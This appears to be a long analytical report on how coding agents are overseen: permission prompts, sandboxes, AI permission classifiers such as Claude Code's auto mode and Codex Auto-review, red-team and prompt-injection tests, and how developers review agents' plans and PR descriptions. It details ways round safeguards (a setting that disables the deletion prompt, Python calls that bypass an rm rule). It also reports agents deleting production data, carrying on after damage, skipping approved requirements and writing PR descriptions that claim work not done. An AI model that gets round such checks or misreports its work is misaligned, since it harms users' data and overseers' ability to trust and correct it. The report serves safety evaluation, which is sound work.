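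The 62% includes people who took very different risks, from someone who once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test` to someone who bypasses every prompt every day. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. All three figures date from before August, when Claude Code began using a permission classifier by default, so they reflect what people did when the usual alternative was a prompt for most commands.

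### What protection is left

| How the user stops being asked | What still protects them |
|---|---|
| "Don't ask again", or a narrow allow rule | Prompts for every other kind of command |
| A broad allow rule, such as any Python command | Prompts for other commands, which the agent seldom needs |
| A sandbox that lets commands run without asking | The operating system blocks files and network addresses outside the boundary |
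| A permission classifier | An AI model blocks actions that it judges dangerous or unrequested |
| Bypass mode | Rules that forbid particular commands, and a prompt before some catastrophic deletions |

In bypass mode, the last remaining prompt appears before Claude Code deletes the user's home folder. Anthropic documents a setting that turns this prompt off, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. If the prompt is left on and nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion. But it recognises only certain delete commands, so the agent can remove the folder in other ways without triggering the prompt.

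Claude Code also has a mode that removes prompts by refusing every action that would have needed one. This suits automated jobs when the required actions are known in advance. An agent building the shop's password-reset page would get stuck the first time it needed a package that nobody had approved in advance.

### Why allowing Python allows almost anything

An allow rule matches the text of a command. A developer who is tired of approving `python run_tests.py` might allow every command that begins with `python`. That also approves, in advance, any Python program the agent writes, including one that could delete the shop's product photos, send the customer list to an outside address or start any other program on the computer.

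A second rule that forbids deletion doesn't help much. If the developer forbids `rm`, the usual delete command, a Python program can still delete the same files with Python's own functions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents mishandling files ("YOLO mode" is slang for bypass mode). In 52 of them, a filter had failed because it checked the text of a command, not its effect.

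Broad allow rules are common. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar tools, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote allow rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote one that permits almost anything. In the second, about a quarter of active users did. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had a rule that always allowed the agent to start a second Codex agent with no approvals.

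### How far a sandbox reduces prompts

A sandbox can remove prompts without anyone having to guess which commands are safe. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use that Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, Codex took 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside its sandbox. In manual mode, only the other 720 would have waited for a person. Reading those prompts at 16 seconds each would still take about three hours.

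The sandbox may have prevented fewer than 9,280 prompts, because many of the actions counted were probably file reads or other routine steps that most tools allow without a prompt. A fair estimate would compare the same work done with and without a sandbox, under the same approval rules.

Sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Codex's sandbox limits file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). Claude Code's covers only shell commands, not the agent's built-in file tools or its connections to outside services, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Sandboxed commands still produce prompts unless the user chooses a setting that lets them run automatically. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) introduces prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or a third agent, Pi, in a separate Linux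 system. That system can access only the folders and network hosts that the user allows.

The difficulty with sandboxes is choosing the boundary. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox fitted the work badly in 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked ordinary jobs such as running tests or building the project. Many tools then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off.

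A sandbox can also allow too much access. The shop's sandbox would not protect customer data if it included a connection to the live customer database. In a similar case in July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production systems during development work.

### How auto mode decides

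Auto mode is Anthropic's name for running Claude Code with a permission classifier. Suppose the shop's agent wants to edit the login page and then clear old reset tokens out of the database. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules. A rule can forbid the action, require a prompt or allow it. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let the agent skip the classifier.
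2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project. Exceptions include its own settings files. The edit to the login page goes through at this step.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including the database command. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands.
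4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

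Anthropic described the two-stage decision in March, but many sessions now run the check on the company's servers, which may divide the work differently.

Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from using them to get an action approved, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. Withholding command output keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate filter scans that output for hostile instructions before the agent reads it. But the classifier also loses useful information. If the agent tries to delete a table called `tokens_old`, the classifier can't use the earlier output to check whether the table really holds old tokens.

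The second stage makes auto mode usable but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Blocking one harmless action in twelve would make an agent very frustrating to use, and users might well go back to bypass mode, where most actions go unchecked.

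The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The user could have cleared that up in a few seconds if the agent had asked.

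Developers can also set limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't deploy until I've looked", the classifier should block deployment until the developer lifts the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't save this as a rule, so the instruction may disappear when Claude Code shortens the earlier conversation in a long session. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent lost an instruction this way. Anthropic recommends a saved rule for anything that must never happen.

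### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as an opt-in research preview for Team plan customers. The mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, new sessions on individual and Team plans began opening in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

Anthropic has since extended the auto mode default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including sessions that reach Claude through another company's cloud. Organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law (HIPAA) still start in Manual mode, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who use those apps don't write code and may never have seen a shell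 command.

### How Codex and Cursor differ

In OpenAI's Auto-review, the reviewing model rules only on requests to leave the sandbox, so it has less to decide than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it normally sees the outputs of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, which Claude Code's classifier doesn't, and it can look things up for itself. It could check what is in `tokens_old`, for example. But hostile text in a command's output can also reach the reviewer.

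After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the automated reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the seven denials, so a person had to step in only three times in 10,000 actions.

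OpenAI has been slower to make this the default. In its May 2026 documentation, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless the user chose Auto-review. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes an August release that lets users make that choice at startup with the `--approve-for-me` option, without changing the settings file.

Cursor relies more on containment. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six tools, Cursor's built-in file tools could read and change any file not on a blocklist, inside or outside the project, without asking. Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, and if a command failed in the sandbox, it offered to rerun it outside. A user could therefore go a long time without seeing a prompt, but the protection depended mostly on where commands ran and very little on what the agent was trying to do.

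### Were auto mode sessions less harmful?

Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how clearly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

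These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged all 63 harmful manual sessions and 937 harmless ones, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged all 63 harmful auto mode sessions and 2,562 harmless ones, perhaps because long unattended runs set off more false alarms, the share would be 2.4%. The published gap would appear even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to tell.

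The users and their work probably differed too. In May and June, users still had to choose auto mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns auto mode off when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, the manual sessions include more of the work in which a mistake can reach 7 on the scale. But auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the mode look worse than it is.

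Since August, Anthropic has been able to make a better comparison. It could take users who accepted the new default and compare their serious incidents per thousand actions before and after the switch, across all sessions and not only the flagged ones. It would also need a comparison group that stayed on manual approval, because newer models arrived during the same months.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, where the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Real traffic contains far fewer deliberate attacks, so the 7% can't be taken as the miss rate in everyday use.

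A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, which has no classifier. Nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves. The test is better evidence for Auto-review. Without it, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI had already released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

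### What 290 reports of damaged files show

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, with others from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. The damage reached beyond the project folder in 42%. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder, because `~` is also the standard abbreviation for that folder. Where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data in 40% of cases. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

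In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. In one of these, the user was cleaning up duplicate files with Cursor and turned off its delete protection because it got in the way. The protection stayed off for everything the agent did afterwards, not just that small job, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports don't show that unapproved sessions cause only about a quarter of the damage, or that they are no more dangerous than others, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind took place and people report disasters far more often than near misses. The reports do show that prompts often fail too. In 31 of them, the prompt hadn't told the user enough to make a sensible decision.

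Zhong and colleagues propose making file changes reversible so that fewer of them need approval in advance. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, and prompts only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a password file. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. But YoloFS protects only files, so it can't take back an email an agent has sent or restore a table in a remote database.

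### Should a classifier be the default?

The case for the new default is that few people were reading the prompts it replaced. If a careful reader stops 90% of dangerous commands, an inattentive user stops none, and the classifier stops 83%, more than nine in ten users would have to be careful for prompts to stop more than the classifier does. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier caught far more than people did, and the gap remains even after a generous allowance for the artificial setting.

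That comparison is with an average user, but the default also affects people who are better than average. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A careful developer can return to Manual mode with a keystroke, but has to notice the change first. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default.

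The default does least for users in bypass mode, who have the most to gain from it. If a user has saved bypass mode as a setting, Claude Code may offer once to switch them, but it won't do so without their agreement. Someone who starts each session with the bypass flag stays in bypass mode. So the default mainly switches people who had been getting prompts, and some of them were reading those prompts.

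A classifier also lets agents do more without supervision. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. If a user would have missed 59% of dangerous actions and the classifier misses 17%, agents would have to attempt about three and a half times as many dangerous actions to cause as much total harm as before. That seems unlikely for someone who runs the same tasks as last year, but more plausible for someone who now leaves four agents running overnight.

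Anthropic also gains from this, since it sells access to its models. It cites auto mode's benefits for long-running work and a 25% increase in pull requests among business users as reasons for the change. It also chose and paid for the tests. These are reasons to want independent evidence, though Anthropic did publish the 17% miss rate and would suffer if auto mode caused a well-known disaster.

Wang and colleagues object to replacing the user's judgement with a model's. They argue that only the user knows what the user wants, and that tricks that fool one model may also fool the model checking it. They also note that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 agent systems they examined relied on an AI model to check each action against the user's intentions. Auto mode and Auto-review do roughly that, so this point is now much weaker. The point about only the user knowing what they want still holds,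 because most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to.

It's also less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Claude Code requires users to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks before they first use bypass mode interactively. A new user who starts in auto mode makes no such choice. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, administrators set the mode for all 550 employees. Yet the Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable for an engineer who knows when to leave auto mode, but harder to accept for an employee who didn't choose the mode or see the command.

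Manual approval had some of the same problem, since few users chose prompts either, and someone who clicks "yes" fifty times without reading has taken responsibility only formally. Still, the prompt gave users a chance to refuse. Claude Code could preserve some of that control by having new users choose a mode before their first session and telling them plainly what the classifier misses. This would take each user less time than answering a handful of permission prompts.

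## Do people read agents' plans, and what does length do to their review?

As permission prompts disappear, the plan is often the only thing a developer approves before the finished change arrives. In Anthropic's usage data, people push back on plans far more than on prompts. But a plan can run to several pages, and a developer running several agents may get a new one every half hour.

### Why agents write at length

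Agents' plans are long partly because they have two readers, as Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) point out in *WAYPOINT*. The developer reads the plan to decide whether the agent has understood the job, and the agent then follows it. For the shop's password-reset page, the developer mainly needs to know that links expire after an hour, that each link works once and that a reset logs out anyone already signed in. The agent also needs file names, the exact change to the database and the commands that run the tests. If everything is in one document, the developer has to find those three points among a hundred sentences that matter only to the agent.

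A written plan does help the agent. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents solved more problems with a standard plan than without one, and more still when the software repeated the plan to them every five steps. That plan had only four steps, so the result supports writing a plan down but doesn't show that a long one helps.

Training may also push models towards longer answers. Developers of chat models have commonly asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and then trained the chat model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If people tend to pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the chat model learns to write more. Researchers documented this bias in the models of 2023 and 2024, and AI companies have since tried to correct it, so it's unclear how much it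 still contributes. A 2025 study by Balepur and others, cited by Felder and colleagues, found that the plans people prefer are not reliably the ones that help them complete a task. Companies also train coding agents on whether their code passes tests, but that doesn't reward the agents for saving the reader's time.

An agent can also add words with almost no effort, whereas an engineer who may spend a day or more writing a ten-page design document has a good reason to leave things out.

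### What a long plan costs to read

Adults read ordinary English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 3,000-word plan takes 12.5 minutes to read. Ten plans a day take just over two hours, or more than ten hours over a five-day week. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on all code review. These estimates cover only the time spent reading the plans. To check that a reset can log out a thief, the developer also has to open the login code and see how it handles sessions.

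The 3,000-word plan is an example, and a plan for a small job may fill half a page. But skimming can be sensible, depending on how long a mistake would take to fix. If a mistake in the plan would take half an hour to fix later, 12.5 minutes of reading is worth the time only if it has at least a 42% chance of catching such a mistake. If the mistake would take 20 hours to fix, a chance of about 1% is enough. The developer has to guess which case applies before reading the plan, and the guess will be least reliable in code they don't know well.

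### How developers review plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 software practitioners, nine of them at large software companies and one a student. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply passed them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One of these five read at most a page before accepting, and said reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another interviewee said an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

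The researchers found these people through their own professional networks, and ten interviews can't show how common any habit is. The interviews are more useful for understanding why people skim. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they already knew the design from the plan. Either habit can work when one person reviews both the plan and the code. Splitting the review between two people is dangerous when the person who approves the plan expects the code reviewer to catch any mistakes and the code reviewer assumes that someone has already settled the design.

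The interviewees often gave small changes straight to the agent without asking for a plan, and planned more for large features and unfamiliar systems. One said that planning becomes more valuable as a feature grows because "uncertainties and inaccuracies increase". This is sensible, but it means people rely on plans most when the plans are likely to be long and the code is least familiar.

Some of the difficulty came from how tools present plans. One interviewee's plan contained several numbered lists, each starting at 1, which made it hard to tell the agent which "step 3" was wrong. Another interviewee had to work through hundreds of lines in a terminal window. Either a shorter plan or a better layout would reduce these problems.

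### What a 39% rejection rate means

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans even though many developers skim them, partly because the figure counts plans, not people or tasks. For example, if developers approved the first plan for 84 of 100 tasks, and rejected four plans before approving the fifth for each of the other 16, they would have rejected 64 of 164 plans, or 39%. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down, so the real pattern could be quite different.

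Anthropic also doesn't report why people rejected plans. A developer might reject a plan because it misunderstands the request, uses a library they dislike, covers more work than they wanted or is too long, or because they thought of a better idea while reading it. All of these reasons require some attention to the plan, so the 39% is reasonable evidence that many people at least look at the agent's plans. It is also better evidence of review than the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts, although people who use plan mode have often chosen to plan and may be more careful than average.

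None of this shows that anyone checked the plan for danger. Suppose the agent proposes to send reset links by text message, and the developer rejects the plan because the shop doesn't store phone numbers. The agent switches to email and the developer approves the new version, though neither version says when the links expire. The rejection looks like careful review, but the approved plan still has a security flaw. To measure whether people check plans for danger, a researcher would have to plant flaws in them and count how many people noticed, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

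HULA, a system described in 2025, requires engineers to approve a plan listing the files an agent intends to change before the agent writes any code. According to Felder and colleagues, engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated, compared with 61% in Claude Code. The engineers using HULA may have been less careful, or its plans may have been better or left less to disagree about.

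### When a flawed plan looks right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers knew that three of the assistant's plans were good and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor step in while the assistant carried them out.

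| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | Participants who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange two sums of money | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The participants seem to have trusted almost any plan that looked orderly. Automation bias may be part of the reason, but some flaws were also hard to see. The money-exchange plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it would always miss one. The plan reads well, and only someone who remembered that rule from the tutorial would have known it would fail.

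The study's measure makes people's judgment look somewhat worse than it was. The researchers counted trust in the credit-card plan as a mistake because the plan had a flaw, but the assistant still completed the task 78% of the time, so people who expected it to work were usually right. For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was good and most people trusted it, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have prevented this, because the mistake came later.

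Another 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 of them changed at least one. Their trust matched the quality of the plans no better than other participants' did. Editing slightly improved the money-exchange plan but lowered the average ratings of all three good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed", but the researchers marked plans down for missing details. Some of the damage may therefore have come from people removing text that they found tedious but the assistant needed. Liu and colleagues similarly found that dropping one phase from a coding agent's standard plan could do more harm than removing the whole plan.

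The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how often current agents produce flawed plans. The participants were paid strangers whose only other stake in the outcome was a small bonus, and developers working on their own projects would probably read more carefully. But the main finding is about how people judge plausible text, and there's no obvious reason why better-written plans would make the remaining flaws easier to spot.

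### Short plans and clarifying questions

If length were the main reason people don't correct plans, they should correct short plans more often. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied short plans. At Microsoft, they built a plan mode for spreadsheets that limited each plan to seven one-sentence steps. The agent could ask questions before writing the plan, such as what period a household budget should cover. The 24 participants used the plan mode for tasks such as drawing up a weekly schedule or choosing a holiday.

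The 24 participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions, but only 10 made any change to the first plan. Only two edited the plan directly, although 14 praised the option. Participants gave about 45% of their requirements in answer to the agent's questions and about 8% after seeing a plan.

Most people left even a seven-sentence plan unchanged, which is some evidence that length isn't the only reason people don't edit plans. A question about the budget period has an obvious answer, but a person reading a plan has to notice on their own that something is wrong or missing. The participants had also just told the agent what they wanted, so the first plan may have needed few changes, and those who left it alone may have read all of it and agreed.

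The study had no long plans for comparison, and a mistake in a personal budget is easy to fix. The final spreadsheets were similar whether or not people used plan mode. But with plan mode, participants used fewer turns correcting the spreadsheet afterwards, and they generally preferred working with a plan when creating something from scratch.

### What a plan leaves out

Even a developer who reads a whole plan can miss constraints that it leaves out. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees got a plan that depended on a connection between two systems, which a network restriction made impossible. The agent hadn't found the restriction because it was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, which they could judge from the plan, rather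 than whether the proposal would work.

The reset page could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent assumes that the customer table contains only customers, but the shop's staff also log in through it. The plan says "let any user reset their password by email". A developer who knows about the staff accounts might question this, because anyone who broke into a staff member's email could then get into the shop's back office. A developer who doesn't know about them would see nothing in the plan to question. A sentence stating the assumption might help that developer, but another thousand words about the form and the email template wouldn't.

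### Whether agents follow the plan

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out. Most coding agents give the model the plan as text to read, with nothing to enforce it. As error messages and file contents accumulate during a session, the plan can have less influence on what the agent does next.

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, using four different models. In the standard version, the instructions told it to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the bug and test the fix. They scored how closely each run followed the plan:

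compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it first reached in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work the plan didn't mention. An agent that finds the code, fixes the bug and stops does two of the four planned phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives an overall score of 0.63.

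How closely agents followed the plan depended on the model. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small completed the phases in order and added work that wasn't in the plan. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems.

Departing from the plan was sometimes the right choice. Each model failed some problems with a plan that it solved without one. In those cases, the plan had typically led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing good code to pass it. Reviewers should therefore want to know when an agent departs from the plan, but shouldn't assume that every departure is a mistake.

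These plans were a fixed routine that the researchers gave to every run, not plans that an agent had written for one job and a person had approved. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied plans that agents had written themselves. They counted a plan as followed only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, though it could do other things in between. On a standard set of software bugs, the three models tested followed between 12% and 25% of their plans.

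Longer plans did worse. The table compares the results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B, with a simple calculation that assumes the agent has a 75% chance of carrying out each step, however long the plan is. The 75% is chosen to fit the data.

| Steps in the plan | Plans followed | Expected at 75% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 48% | 42% (3 steps) |
| 4 to 5 | 22% | 24% (5 steps) |
| 6 to 7 | 14% | 13% (7 steps) |
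| 8 to 10 | 6% | 6% (10 steps) |
| More than 10 | 4% | 4% (11 steps) |

The match is close, so these results don't show that agents follow each step less faithfully as plans get longer. A longer plan gives the agent more chances to miss a step. Either way, a reviewer who approves a ten-step plan should expect at least one step to go differently than planned. The other two models also did worse with longer plans, though the decline was less smooth, and there were few very long plans to test. The automatic check could also have missed steps that an agent carried out in an unexpected way, and all three are open models, weaker than the best commercial agents.

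Felder and colleagues studied conditions closer to everyday use, in which developers added their own requirements to plans in the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. The agents failed to carry out 7 of the 18 added requirements that the researchers could assess. Six of the seven concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages. People can easily miss that these steps were skipped, because the finished software can look and behave the same without them. The sample is small, but it comes from recent models and from plans that people had approved.

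Someone who reads the plan instead of the code takes the risk that the plan is wrong or that the agent didn't follow it. Felder and colleagues cite interviews with experienced developers who sometimes treated plans as a stand-in for the agent's work. This saves time, but it is safe only if another check, such as a test written by someone who knows the requirements, confirms that the code implements the important parts of the plan.

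### When the PR description doesn't match the code

Once the work is finished, a busy reviewer may rely on the PR description in much the same way. Most descriptions are short. In *PR4Code* (2026), a collection of PRs from Java and Python projects, the median description is 13 lines long for Java and 15 for Python. The longest exceed 30,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, and would take about 20 minutes to read.

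A short description doesn't help reviewers if it is wrong. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used an automatic score to look for mismatches between descriptions and code in 23,247 agent PRs. The score reflects whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentions changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. It flagged 406 PRs, or 1.7%.

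When the researchers checked 600 PRs by hand, the score had caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the PRs it flagged were real cases. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of its PRs would have clear mismatches, but this estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 100 agent PRs a month might see two or three seriously misleading descriptions.

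The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and in 22% it left out significant changes. An example of the first type would be a description that says reset links expire after an hour when the code never makes them expire. Someone reading only the description would think the agent had dealt with the most important security requirement.

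Projects accepted only 28% of the flagged PRs, compared with 80% of the rest. Gong and colleagues suggest that misleading descriptions undermine reviewers' trust, but most of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 flagged PRs and had only eight of them accepted. Many of Copilot's flagged PRs were probably unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and for descriptions saying that the agent is starting work. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged PRs and 82% for the others. Projects therefore merged most of the other agents' flagged PRs, either because the mismatches were harmless or because nobody noticed them.

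Other studies are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions generally match their code closely. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared PR descriptions with commit messages. The average similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people, so agents were only slightly worse at summarising a whole PR.

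However, a high similarity score is only weak evidence that a description is accurate. A sentence saying that reset tokens expire after an hour is similar to code that creates reset tokens, even if the code leaves out the expiry. These scores detect a description of the wrong change better than they detect one false detail in a description of the right change, and the false detail can matter more to a reviewer.

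### Is length itself the problem?

Pull requests (PRs) with long descriptions tend to take longer to review. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) cite research from before coding agents in which description length was the strongest predictor of how long a PR stayed open. But they also found that developers are more likely to write a description when the change is complex. A complex change takes longer to explain and review, and it gives the developer more chances to make a mistake. Long descriptions would therefore accompany slow reviews even if reviewers didn't mind the extra reading.

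The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 PRs from five agents. Codex used the most headings and lists, and 83% of its PRs were merged. Copilot wrote long descriptions with less structure, and 43% of its PRs were merged. But Codex also made smaller changes, and its median PR was merged or closed in just over a minute (0.02 hours). A person could read fewer than 300 words in that time, so the result is weak evidence of how headings help a careful reviewer. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the faster reviews may reflect simpler changes or better code.

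A description's content may matter more than its length. In about 80,000 PRs from 156 projects, Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that saying what kind of feedback the author wanted was the most consistent predictor of a good outcome. PRs that did so were more likely to be merged and drew more discussion. Authors who ask for particular feedback may also be more experienced or more cooperative, so the request may not have caused all of the difference. But adding a request takes little effort. With "Please check that old links stop working", the reset page's description would be seven words longer and the reviewer would know where to look.

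The closest thing to a direct test is Hossain and colleagues' experiment with permission prompts. People who got more facts approved fewer unsafe requests, so extra text can improve a decision when it contains relevant facts. But people typically answered those prompts in under a minute, and the result may not hold for someone reading their tenth 3,000-word plan of the day.

None of these studies gave reviewers a short and a long version of the same plan or PR description. A researcher could write a 500-word and a 3,000-word plan for the reset page, leave the expiry out of both, and randomly assign each developer one version. If fewer readers of the long version noticed the omission, the extra length would be the cause. A third version could use the extra words to list the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, which would help separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail.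 Until someone runs such a test, the main reason to prefer shorter plans is that they certainly take less time to read. None of these studies measured whether they also lead to better decisions.

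## Which interfaces help a reviewer judge large changes without reading every line?

Cutting a plan or PR description from 3,000 words to 300 saves the reader about 11 minutes, but it does harm if it removes the reason to reject the work. Suppose an agent writes a 1,000-line change that adds password reset. A short, accurate summary might read "Adds password reset by email. All tests pass." That wouldn't make a reviewer stop, but another short, accurate summary of the same change would: "Reset links never expire. The agent wrote all 14 tests that passed and did not run the shop's own login tests."

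A trustworthy summary includes whatever would change the reviewer's decision. The reviewer must also be able to check it against the underlying work, because an agent that misunderstood the job will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. Linking each claim to the code or test result behind it makes checking faster. Suppose a summary makes ten claims, one of them false, and each takes five minutes to check. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes checking three at random has a 30% chance of finding the false one. If links cut each check to one minute, the reviewer can check all ten in ten minutes.

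Gong and colleagues found PR descriptions that claimed changes the code didn't contain, and descriptions that omitted significant changes. Links from a description to the code would expose the first problem but not the second. To catch omissions, an interface can require the agent to answer fixed questions, such as what it did not check. It can also build part of the summary directly from the diff, so that every changed file appears in it.

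### Plans that show their assumptions

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the VS Code editor, to make agents' plans easier to review. The agent still writes one plan for itself and the developer, but Waypoint folds the detailed instructions away until someone opens them. The developer sees:

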